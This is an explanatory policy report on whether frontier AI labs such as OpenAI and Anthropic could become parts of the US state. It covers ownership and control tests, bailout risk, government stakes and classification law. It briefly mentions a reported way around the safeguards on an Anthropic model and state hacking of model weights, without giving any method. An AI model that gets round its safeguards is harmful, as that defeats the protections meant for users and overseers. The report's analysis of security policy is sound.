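# Whether frontier AI labs could become arms of the state, and what that would mean for state and corporate secrets

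## What it would mean for an AI lab to become part of the state

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models, and in late 2026 it is an open question in Washington whether they will remain ordinary private businesses. In February President Trump said that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The two sides were still in court in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In July OpenAI was discussing whether to give the government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force under the Director of National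 Intelligence. By 1 December senior officials were telling reporters to take seriously his idea of a federal stake in Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the industry runs on (Townhall, 2026, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*). These events raise the questions of how far a company can move towards the state before it becomes part of it, and what happens to the secrets on both sides when it does.

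A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training. A lab also has algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable), employees who know them, and a claim on scarce computing capacity. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in which the blogger thezvi collects figures from the company's prospectus and the press, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and had signed up for around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years.

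Some of the other people who want these things work for governments. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors in the same prospectus that state-sponsored hackers could break in and take data about its models, spies could get hired under false names, and outsiders could pressure its staff. The models' capabilities are also in demand. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* takes that decision as an admission that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products, which is most of the argument for state control.

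### Five tests of how far a company belongs to the state

American law has no single line between public and private bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) puts the number of federal organizations that are part public and part private in the hundreds, and places them on a spectrum from closest to the executive branch to furthest from it. The five tests below were devised for this report to place a company on that spectrum. No court applies them as a set, and a company can score high on one and low on another.

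1. Who owns it? Ownership means the shares and the profits that come with them. At the price investors paid in March 2026, 5% of OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The government already holds about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, which makes it the largest single shareholder, yet it took no seat on the board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes weaker forms still: non-voting shares, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. A state with those would share in the profits and have no say.

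2. Who can overrule its managers? The power may come from votes, board seats, a legal veto or a direct order, and it need not follow ownership even where no government is involved. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share that always carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, while a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. A government could hold something comparable, a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions and hardly any capital. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports calls for golden shares in AI companies, for use when public safety is under threat. The Cairo Review regards control as the test that matters most for labs, since the fight in 2026 was over who decides when a model is safe to release.

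3. Which public functions does it perform? A function counts as public here if the state would otherwise have to do the work itself or go without: defence, intelligence, policing, the writing of binding rules. Private form is no bar to it. In 2002 Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a nonprofit corporation whose officers are not federal officers, and gave it the job of setting auditing standards for listed companies. A lab that ran cyber operations for an intelligence service would be performing a public function. A lab that sold a ministry help with its letters would not.

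4. Could company and state do without each other? Dependence can run either way. The labs need help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign markets, and the armed forces want the best models. The quarrel with Anthropic gives a rough measurement. Trump ordered agencies off the company's products in February, but by early June, The Cairo Review relates, press reports had the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, part of the government found this supplier hard to give up even in the middle of a public feud.

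5. Which law binds it? An ordinary company answers to its shareholders under company law and to regulators under rules for its industry. A public body must respect constitutional rights and, depending on its type, may have to open its records to the public and hire under civil-service rules. The label that Congress puts on the body does not settle the matter, as the case of Amtrak shows.

Congress had written into law that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was not a government entity. Michael Lebron sued Amtrak for rejecting a display of his, and in 1995 the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for the purposes of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, the justices relied on three facts: the government had created the corporation by special law, had done so to further governmental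 objectives, and had kept permanent authority to appoint most of the directors. The Court called Amtrak a governmental entity again in 2015, JURIST reported in *Supreme Court rules Amtrak is government entity, punts on regulatory power*.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would meet none of those three conditions. Whether a lab meets them matters because the First Amendment protects private companies against the government and restrains the government's own bodies. In August 2026 a federal district court found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights. A month later, however, a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. A lab that met the *Lebron* conditions would probably lose its First Amendment protection against the government, and its users could raise free-speech claims against it.

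### Four familiar types

| | Owner | Who can overrule managers | Public function | Mutual dependence | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | Shareholders | The board; the state only as customer and through security rules | Makes weapons, does not decide their use | High on both sides | Company law, plus procurement and secrecy rules |
| Los Alamos | Federal government | The Department of Energy | Designs nuclear weapons | Close to total | Federal contract and nuclear secrecy law; staff outside the civil service |
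| Fannie Mae before 2008 | Shareholders | A board that shareholders mostly elected, within limits set by Congress | Keeps mortgage credit flowing | High on both sides | Its own federal charter |
| Regulated utility | Usually shareholders | The board, but a public commission sets prices | Supplies everyone in its area | Neither can easily leave | Company law, plus utility regulation |

A defence contractor such as Lockheed Martin belongs to its investors, and the government cannot dismiss its chief executive. But the government, as the main customer, writes the specification for a fighter aircraft, audits the costs and decides which foreign states may buy one. The contractor may decline to bid. The Cairo Review predicts that the leading American labs will end up close to this arrangement, with private owners, cleared staff and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. The comparison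 is imperfect because a contractor builds a weapon to order for the government, whereas a lab sells much the same model to a bank, a student and an army. An official who restricts the model may therefore restrict it for all three.

Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were developed, has nearly the reverse arrangement. The government owns the laboratory and sets its mission, and a contractor runs it. The University of California was the sole contractor from 1943 until 2006. The Congressional Research Service traces this model to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly and a contractor could hire them without civil-service rules. A government could therefore fully nationalise an AI lab without making its researchers civil servants.

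Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored enterprise that buys mortgages from lenders so that they can lend again. In 1990 Congress defined such enterprises as privately owned companies with a federal charter, a board on which private owners elect the majority, and no power to commit the government's money. Investors still lent to Fannie Mae at low interest rates because they believed the state would stand behind its debts. Some scholars think this implicit guarantee belongs in the definition. Cheap borrowing allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, a similar enterprise, to expand their combined mortgage portfolios from $136 billion in 1990 to $1.6 trillion in 2003. Even after the government took over both companies in 2008, a federal appeals court declined to treat Fannie Mae as part of the government, reasoning that the takeover was not permanent.

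The state can decide much of what an electric utility does without owning any of it. A public commission approves the company's prices and can disallow its spending, and the company must serve every customer in its area. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Kim offers as a precedent for public control of computing power, also supplies electricity, but it is a federal corporation. The size of the government's stake in a lab is therefore a poor guide to how much of the lab's conduct the government decides.

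### Whose secrets are at stake

With closer ties, information as well as money would pass between a lab and the state, and that information has several owners. The lab's own secrets are its weights, its methods for building models, its plans, such as release dates, and its unpublished safety test results. Someone who steals the weights gets one model, which loses value as better ones appear, while someone who learns the methods can train the next model, given enough chips. A researcher who changes employer can also take a method along by remembering it.

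American officials have started to treat these company secrets as their own concern. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that the Justice Department formed a task force in November 2026 to protect US AI technology from foreign states and criminals. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises media reports that the Super Intelligence Force is also due to examine whether labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a duty would give the government a record of each lab's weak points.

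The government's secrets include the classified data that an intelligence agency may feed into a model. Its analysts' queries are sensitive too, because a long run of them about one port or minister reveals what the agency is investigating and what it doesn't yet know. The agency may also keep a stock of unpatched software flaws, each of which it can use to enter an adversary's network until someone fixes it.

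Customers send a lab their contracts, source code and medical records. Rival labs are also exposed when one government office tests unreleased models from several of them, or when they share a supplier. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. In mid-2026, according to public reporting cited by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos, and the government temporarily restricted access to the model.

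A single fact can fall under several of these headings. Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in software that a bank uses. The bank wants the flaw fixed, the lab may want to publish it, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep it secret if a foreign ministry runs the same software.

### Classified information and trade secrets

Separate bodies of law protect corporate and state secrets. A trade secret is business information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner alone decides what to keep secret, and a judge examines the claim only if a dispute reaches court. For state secrets, officials with authority from the president make that decision. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, they classify information at one of three levels, depending on whether they expect its disclosure to cause damage, serious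 damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security.

Officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. If a lab develops a training method on its own and the government does not own or control it, officials cannot classify the method merely because it is dangerous. Older statutes go further in narrow fields. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear weapons data can be secret no matter who produced it, and under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can block publication of a patent application. Officials can also classify more of a lab's work as the lab does more research for the government.

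Trade secret law and classification also bind different people. Trade secret law binds people who promised to keep the secret, such as employees and business partners, and people who get it by theft or deceit. A rival who develops the same method independently, or works it out by studying the product, may use it freely, and protection ends once the method is public. People who handle classified information need a security clearance and must sign an agreement that normally lasts for life, but prosecutors can use the Espionage Act of 1917 even against people who never signed anything. Classified information also stays restricted after a leak, so an engineer with a clearance may not confirm the contents of a secret document that newspapers have already printed.

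The penalties for stealing trade secrets and mishandling defence secrets overlap. A company that loses a trade secret can sue for damages, and the thief risks up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. Mishandling defence secrets can also bring up to ten years, but passing them to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. A firm that breaks the rules can lose its permission to do classified work, and would then lose much of its revenue if the government is its main customer.

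For a lab, the larger difference between trade secrets and classified information may be the freedom to speak. It can publish its own trade secrets, but only the government can release classified information. Under an executive order of June 2026, labs may volunteer their models for government testing over a 30-day period before release, with classified tests and a promise of confidentiality. The model remains the lab's trade secret, but the tests remain the government's secret, so a lab whose model did badly might be unable to tell its customers exactly how.

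### Four positions

Some observers expect the state to become involved through money, either by taking the public stakes that Trump has floated or by rescuing indebted AI builders, as Horowitz fears in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. Others expect governments to take control for national security reasons. Among them is Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, who warned in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and spurns the military invites nationalisation. A different worry is that the labs will exercise state power themselves, and Higdon argues in *The CEO and the Spy* that private control of AI already puts intelligence and military matters beyond democratic oversight. Still others believe the labs will and should stay private. Adam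 Thierer argues that they should in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he says every major technological revolution has eventually led to calls for state control and treats the present calls as the latest example.

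## The case that money will bring the state in: rescue and public ownership

The AI industry pays for its growth with borrowed money and promises of future spending. If the expected revenue doesn't come, the companies and their creditors may ask the government for help. A government may also buy stakes in thriving AI companies to get a share of the profits or a say in decisions. As far as is publicly known, the US government has neither rescued a frontier lab nor bought a stake in one. But it has rescued companies in other industries on terms that gave it control of them, and since 2025 it has taken shares in dozens of firms.

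### How a company becomes too big to fail

In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained to a congressional commission why the government had rescued banks, in testimony that appears in Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). He called a firm too big to fail when its disorderly collapse would cost the wider economy far more than preventing it. A huge company whose collapse hurt only its own shareholders would not meet that definition.

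The damage usually spreads through linked debts. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 AI deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. In this arrangement, which economists call circular financing, a cloud company or chipmaker buys shares in an AI company, which then borrows more and promises to spend heavily on the investor's chips or computing.

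Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 included a deal of this kind. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares alongside the public sale, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google also sells Anthropic computing power, so if Anthropic ran into trouble, Google would lose orders at the same time as its Anthropic shares lost value. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* reports that the IMF calls this wrong-way risk and attributes about $320 billion of the debt to the companies that receive the investments. The investors themselves guarantee some of that debt.

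These sums measure different things, so they can't be added into a single exposure. The IMF also judged the investors to be generally sound. In one of its scenarios, a reversal of AI investment lowers world output by up to 0.4% by 2028. US output fell by about 4% in the recession around the 2008 crisis, so the scenario by itself is much milder than the disaster Bernanke had in mind. A chain of defaults on top of the reversal could make the damage worse.

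A government may also rescue a firm because it needs what the firm makes. In 1971 Congress guaranteed up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, an aircraft maker and major military supplier. The Senate approved the bill by a single vote. An AI lab that the armed forces relied on could ask for a rescue on the same grounds.

Lenders who expect a rescue charge less interest. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab owes $100 billion and has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year, and that its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. Their expected loss is 5% of 60%, or 3% a year, so they charge a spread of 3 percentage points over the rate for a borrower who could not default. If they believe the government would repay them in half of all defaults, their expected loss falls to 1.5%, they accept a spread of 1.5 points, and the lab saves $1.5 billion a year. That saving is the value of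 the implicit guarantee. No legislature has voted for this subsidy, but if the lenders are right, taxpayers face a 2.5% chance each year of a $60 billion bill, or an average of $1.5 billion a year.

Cheap credit then encourages the lab to take risks. If the lab doubles its chance of default to 10%, perhaps by building data centres for customers it has yet to find, lenders who expect no rescue would charge 6 percentage points of extra interest. Lenders who expect a rescue half the time would charge 3, the same as a careful lab with no prospect of rescue would pay. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take larger risks when somebody else bears part of the loss. The borrowing also brings in more creditors, whose losses would make a rescue harder to refuse.

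### The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The closest precedent is the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that could borrow cheaply because investors assumed the government would back their debt. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages, close to half the US market. As house prices fell, losses eroded the companies' capital and investors began to doubt that their debt was safe. In July Congress gave the Treasury power to lend to them and buy their shares. In early September their regulator placed them in conservatorship, which gave it the powers of their directors and shareholders, and both got new chief executives.

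The Treasury promised up to $100 billion for each company and later raised the limit. In return, each company gave it $1 billion of senior preferred shares, which paid a 10% dividend before other shareholders received anything, and warrants to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares at a token price. The usual explanation for the 79.9% figure is that at 80% the government might have had to put the companies' debts on its own books.

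The companies drew about $190 billion in all. In 2012 the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all their profits went to the government, and by 2019 it had received about $300 billion. Holders of the companies' ordinary bonds got all their money back, while shareholders lost almost everything and spent years suing. Officials had called the arrangement temporary, but in 2025, after seventeen years, both companies were still in conservatorship and the Treasury had still not exercised its warrants.

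Within a few days, the government honored a promise that appeared in no law, which protected the lenders. It gained control through the regulator's powers before it owned any ordinary shares, and nobody had set a date for giving it back.

No American regulator has comparable power to take over an AI lab, so an insolvent lab would go to an ordinary bankruptcy court unless Congress quickly passed a law, as it did in July 2008. Labs also get much of their money from shareholders, and a fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer but does not by itself push anyone into default. Fannie Mae, by contrast, had issued debt that many banks and foreign central banks treated as almost as safe as the Treasury's.

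### OpenAI's "backstop"

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips and data centres. She said a federal guarantee would lower the cost of the loans and let a company borrow more against the same amount of its own money. This is the calculation described above, except that the government's promise would be explicit rather than assumed.

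David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied within a day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had several frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Friar withdrew the word.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI was ever planning for an actual bailout. He thinks the company gains more from the impression that the government would not let it fail. Investors who worry about a bubble will lend or invest more readily if a rescue seems likely, and politicians will hesitate to withdraw support from an industry whose collapse could bring down the stock market. Leicht opens with the example of the East India Company, which Britain rescued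 in the 1770s because the country could not do without it.

Leicht traces the impression to three sources. AI shares drive the stock market, and this president takes pride in a rising market. OpenAI has signed deals with chipmakers, established American corporations and foreign governments, all of which might plead on OpenAI's behalf. And AI matters to the economy and to national security. Leicht accepts that the country needs AI, and he favours the public sharing some of the industry's risks. But he objects when one company uses that need to win special treatment over its competitors.

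Sacks's answer to Friar depends on whether the country could lose OpenAI and keep the rest of the industry. Leicht doubts that it could, because the failure of the best-known lab would break the web of deals and frighten investors away from the others. The events of 2026 give some support to both views. Anthropic has grown enough that it could plausibly take over many of OpenAI's customers. But Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, has also bought shares in Anthropic, so a crash at either lab would hurt some of the same backers.

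If Leicht is right about the motive, Friar's remark was a blunder, because an implicit guarantee works only while nobody asks about it. Once she raised the subject, the White House had to respond, and it said no.

### The market falls of November 2026

A year later investors began to test that answer. Bonds and shares of AI companies had been falling since October because investors feared that revenue from data centres would arrive too late to service the debt. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* compares 110 bonds over the three months to early December. The typical spread rose by 1.18 percentage points on bonds issued by data-centre projects and by 0.18 on those of major cloud companies. Investors sold unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, until the yield reached about 17.5% a year.

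Anthropic went public in the middle of this, on 19 November. Its shares were priced at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders. The main US share indexes reached seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day, Nvidia fell by more than 12% after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, was looking into the chipmaker's accounts. By then Anthropic's shares had fallen more than 20%, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*, which apparently measured from the opening price.

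The price of insurance against default gives a rough test of whether lenders expect a rescue. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that insurance against a CoreWeave default had reached 1,314 basis points, or 13.14% of the insured sum a year. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, as in the example above, that price corresponds to a 22% chance of default each year. The chance the market expects is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also want payment for taking the risk. Even so, a buyer who was confident of a government rescue would not pay that much.

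So in late 2026 there was little sign of an implicit guarantee for the weakest builders of data centres. The labs were in a different position, with Anthropic raising more than $100 billion by issuing new shares in the same weeks. That total includes the private sale to the technology companies, some of which had committed the money earlier. If public money reaches the labs at all, it may therefore do so indirectly, through support for the heavily indebted companies that house their computers.

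Nvidia's shares recovered on 23 November, when its board reinstated its chief executive under pressure from Trump, and the company gained nearly a trillion dollars in market value. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, said Nvidia had now officially become too big to fail. That is a loose use of the term, since the government spent nothing and no creditor was about to lose money. But investors learned that the president would step in personally when the most valuable AI company was in trouble, and they may consider that when they next price the debt of a company that matters to him.

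### Would the government pay?

Leicht gives three reasons why the government might refuse a rescue. The first is that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, regardless of their stock market value. The carmakers that Washington saved in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a swing state in presidential elections. AI labs employ few people, mostly in California, which is not a swing state. The strategic argument would also weaken just when the labs needed it, because a lab that had missed its revenue forecasts would have trouble persuading Congress that its product was vital.

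AI shares have become a larger part of Americans' savings since Leicht wrote. By October 2026 Nvidia alone made up 8% of the S&P 500, which many retirement plans follow. The economist Justin Wolfers estimated that the first fall in its shares that November cost Americans about $240 billion, or nearly $2,000 per household. People with retirement accounts vote in every state, and they may give a president a motive for a rescue that the labs' small workforce does not.

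His second reason is that others could reuse much of what a failed lab leaves behind. Many of the data centres exist only as contracts, so cancelling them would destroy no buildings. The finished ones could serve other tenants at a lower rent, whereas a closed car plant is expensive to convert. Lenders seem to agree to some extent. Reuters reported that CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, while buyers of its unsecured bonds wanted a yield of about 17.5%. But the chips age quickly and would fetch less if several companies had to sell them at once.

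The third reason is that AI companies are unpopular and a bailout would be even less popular. The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog, urged Democrats in a November press release to reject public funds for the industry in advance and under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Its director, Jeff Hauser, wants the message to the companies to be "not one dollar more". Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* likewise urges policymakers to prepare their refusal before the crash, because once it comes, lobbyists will demand a decision within days. Senator Bernie Sanders thinks the industry's billionaires should pay for any rescue.

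Horowitz reaches the same conclusion from the right. He recalls that the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement against government spending, and accuses Republicans of drifting into the same policy on a larger scale. He thinks competition with China cannot justify rescuing every company that borrowed too much.

A rescue on the scale of 2008 would need money from Congress, where a new Democratic majority takes its seats in January 2027. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt and rising interest costs leave policymakers much less room than in the past to support the economy after a shock. They recommend limits on borrowing in the AI sector and on banks' exposure to it. Such limits reduce moral hazard before a crisis, whereas politicians may break a vow never to fund a rescue once a panic begins. The US government denied that it stood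 behind Fannie Mae, then rescued it in 2008.

### Overt and covert bailouts

The government can help a troubled company without giving it money. After many American savings banks collapsed in the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block divided bailouts into overt and covert ones. Overt bailouts are cash payments, loans or guarantees, while covert ones are looser rules, tax relief or protection from competitors, designed so that few people notice whom they are meant to save.

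*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) applies the term "bailout" to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026. The bill would enact many of the energy policies that the industry wants and speed up data-centre construction, but it contains no payment to AI companies. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see it as part of a wider effort, and also cite a White House request that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents and a signal from the SEC that it would exempt certain data-centre debt from important rules.

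The label "bailout" fits some of these measures better than others. A bailout, in the ordinary sense, saves a company or its creditors from the losses of its failure. Faster permits help healthy and failing companies alike, and a government might want them for reasons unrelated to a bubble. Limits on liability come closer to a bailout, because they move losses from the company that caused them to the people who suffered them. If the SEC's exemption makes risky data-centre debt easier to package and sell, more pension funds and insurers will own that debt, and a later government will find it harder to let the borrowers fail.

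### Saving the assets without the shareholders

A government can keep a company's work going and still let its owners lose their money. The US government did roughly this with General Motors in 2009. The old company went bankrupt, its shareholders got nothing, and a new company used public money to buy the useful factories and brands. The Treasury ended up with about 61% of the new company. It had sold all its shares by the end of 2013, losing around $11 billion overall.

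This approach removes some of the moral hazard, because managers and shareholders who gamble with the company still lose everything. To remove all of it, lenders must lose money too. In the illustrative example, the lab could borrow cheaply only because its lenders hoped a rescue would repay them. A rescue that wiped out the shareholders but repaid the bonds would give the next borrower's lenders reason to hope for the same.

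In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want the government to go further and keep the labs it rescues. Bruce Schneier is a security expert, and Nathan Sanders has no connection to the senator whose plan is discussed below. They suspect that the labs will never earn lasting profits, because models are very expensive to train and go out of date within months, rival models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Yet more and more people use these products and would miss them. They see providing a service that the public values but investors cannot profit from as a natural job for the state.

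The proposal would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on what it could charge. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and salaries would fall to civil-service levels. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs, though they are far smaller than OpenAI.

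The pay rule may be the plan's weakest part. Much of a lab's value is in what its researchers know, and they can leave. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge this but reply that the remaining private labs may no longer pay so well. That would be true after a crash that ruined the whole industry. If only one lab failed, its researchers could move to Google, leaving the government with ageing models and high electricity costs. Hiring the researchers through a contractor, as at Los Alamos, would solve part of the problem but would mean higher salaries.

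Schneier and Sanders's plan also directly addresses Leicht's objection. Leicht expects voters to take a crash as proof that AI was never so important, while Schneier and Sanders would tell them it proves only that AI is a bad investment. Which interpretation voters accept may depend on how many people are using the products when the money runs out.

### Shares that the government already holds

The government can take a stake in a company without waiting for a crash. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of Intel for about $8.9 billion, most of it in grants the company had already won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received warrants to buy a further 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. By June 2026 the stake was worth about $50 billion, according to a Reuters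 column by Mike Dolan, and Trump was saying he should have asked for more.

*USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes how Intel came to agree to the government taking a stake. Board papers that emerged in a shareholder lawsuit record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to the same papers, the chief financial officer was told that refusing would have consequences. The papers were prepared for the board, and the full notes of its meetings remain under seal at Intel's request. If the papers are accurate, the government could dictate terms to Intel before it owned any shares, because Intel needed the grants.

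In June 2025 the government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share cost the government nothing. It lets the president choose one director and veto closing certain plants, transferring production abroad or moving the headquarters.

CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gives that total as of December 2026 and calls it unprecedented. The holdings range from small mining companies to Intel, and Dolan's column adds several quantum computer developers. Dolan also cites the Cornell historian Nicholas Mulder, who says states around the world have taken over half a trillion dollars of assets since 2020. Mulder regards this as the fourth wave of nationalisation in a century.

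### Shares that it might take in AI companies

For the frontier labs themselves, all of this is still only talk. Dolan cites a June 2026 report by the news site NOTUS that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with Altman and others at major AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving up shares. The returns could go to public purposes or even to households as dividends. Trump said such a plan would almost be a partnership with the American public. The 5% stake in OpenAI discussed in July fits such a plan.

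Bernie Sanders's much larger proposal, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would force OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies to hand over half their stock. PYMNTS reports that the fund would hold voting shares and get as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could influence company policy directly. Sanders argues that the public should share in the profits and decisions because the companies built their models on books, artwork, computer code and conversations that generations of people produced.

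Half of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have been worth around $635 billion at the closing price on its first day of trading. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so a compulsory transfer of that size would almost certainly end up in court. Unless the law also cancelled the founders' fixed 50.1% of Anthropic's ordinary votes, the government's half of the stock would carry only about a quarter of the votes, and its power would depend on the board seats.

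The idea of a federal stake in Nvidia is at an even earlier stage. Primack expects resistance in Congress, where members of both parties are unhappy with the company and the White House. He also thinks the president has leverage, because Nvidia's chief executive owes him his job.

Trump and Sanders want different things from public ownership. Trump talks of partnership and dividends, so shares that pay dividends but carry no votes could satisfy him. Sanders wants workers and the public to help decide what the technology is for, and shares without votes would not achieve that. According to Dolan, the objections to both are that a state shareholder may scare off private investors, bring party politics into the company and lose taxpayers' money.

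Public ownership may also make a later rescue more likely, because a government that owns part of a lab loses money and is embarrassed if the lab fails. Lenders know this, so if a federal stake raised the chance of rescue in the earlier example from 50% to 70%, the spread would fall from 1.5 points to 0.9. The hidden subsidy would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

### What each kind of share allows

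| Holding | What the government could do | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Collect dividends, or sell | The published accounts of a listed company; in an unlisted one, whatever the contract provides |
| Warrants | Buy shares later at a fixed price | Very little until then |
| Minority stake with votes | Vote on directors and mergers, and tip a close vote | What other shareholders see, plus certain company records on request and for a proper reason |
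| Half the votes and half the board | Block most decisions, but force none through alone | Board papers, which may cover release plans, security breaches and unpublished test results |
| Golden share | Veto the decisions on an agreed list | Notice of those decisions and the facts needed to judge them |

None of these holdings includes a right to copy a lab's model weights or read its customers' data. A board seat brings the largest change. Directors see a company's plans and problems before the public does, and they owe it confidentiality. A government-appointed director would owe that duty to a company the government also regulates.

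A golden share is probably the best option for a state that cares more about security than money. It would need no budget, and it could let the government veto the sale of a lab to a foreign buyer, the transfer of weights to a data centre abroad or the release of a model that had failed a safety test. But a veto over releases is useful only to someone who understands the test results, so the officials who held it would soon ask for far more of the lab's unpublished work than an ordinary shareholder sees.

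## The case that governments will take control for national security

A government may also want control of a lab that needs no rescue and has sold the government no shares. It may fear what a rival state could do with the lab's models, or decide that its own armed forces need them. People who expect governments to take control disagree mainly about how it will happen. Some expect a single national project like the Manhattan Project, while others expect officials to acquire many smaller powers one at a time.

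### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI, made the best-known case for a single government AI project in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. He called his main claim a description of what would happen, though he plainly thought the alternatives were worse.

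His argument is about military power. He expects that superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans, would design weapons and break into networks so well that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He concludes that no state would leave such a technology to a start-up. Events up to late 2026 support a narrower claim, that frontier models already matter for cyber operations. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos, and The Cairo Review says that Anthropic placed engineers inside the agency to help with its work against Chinese networks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and his claim about the arsenal remains a forecast.

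Aschenbrenner's second premise is that a private company cannot keep such a system from a determined foreign state. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to build a national project, went further and called all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

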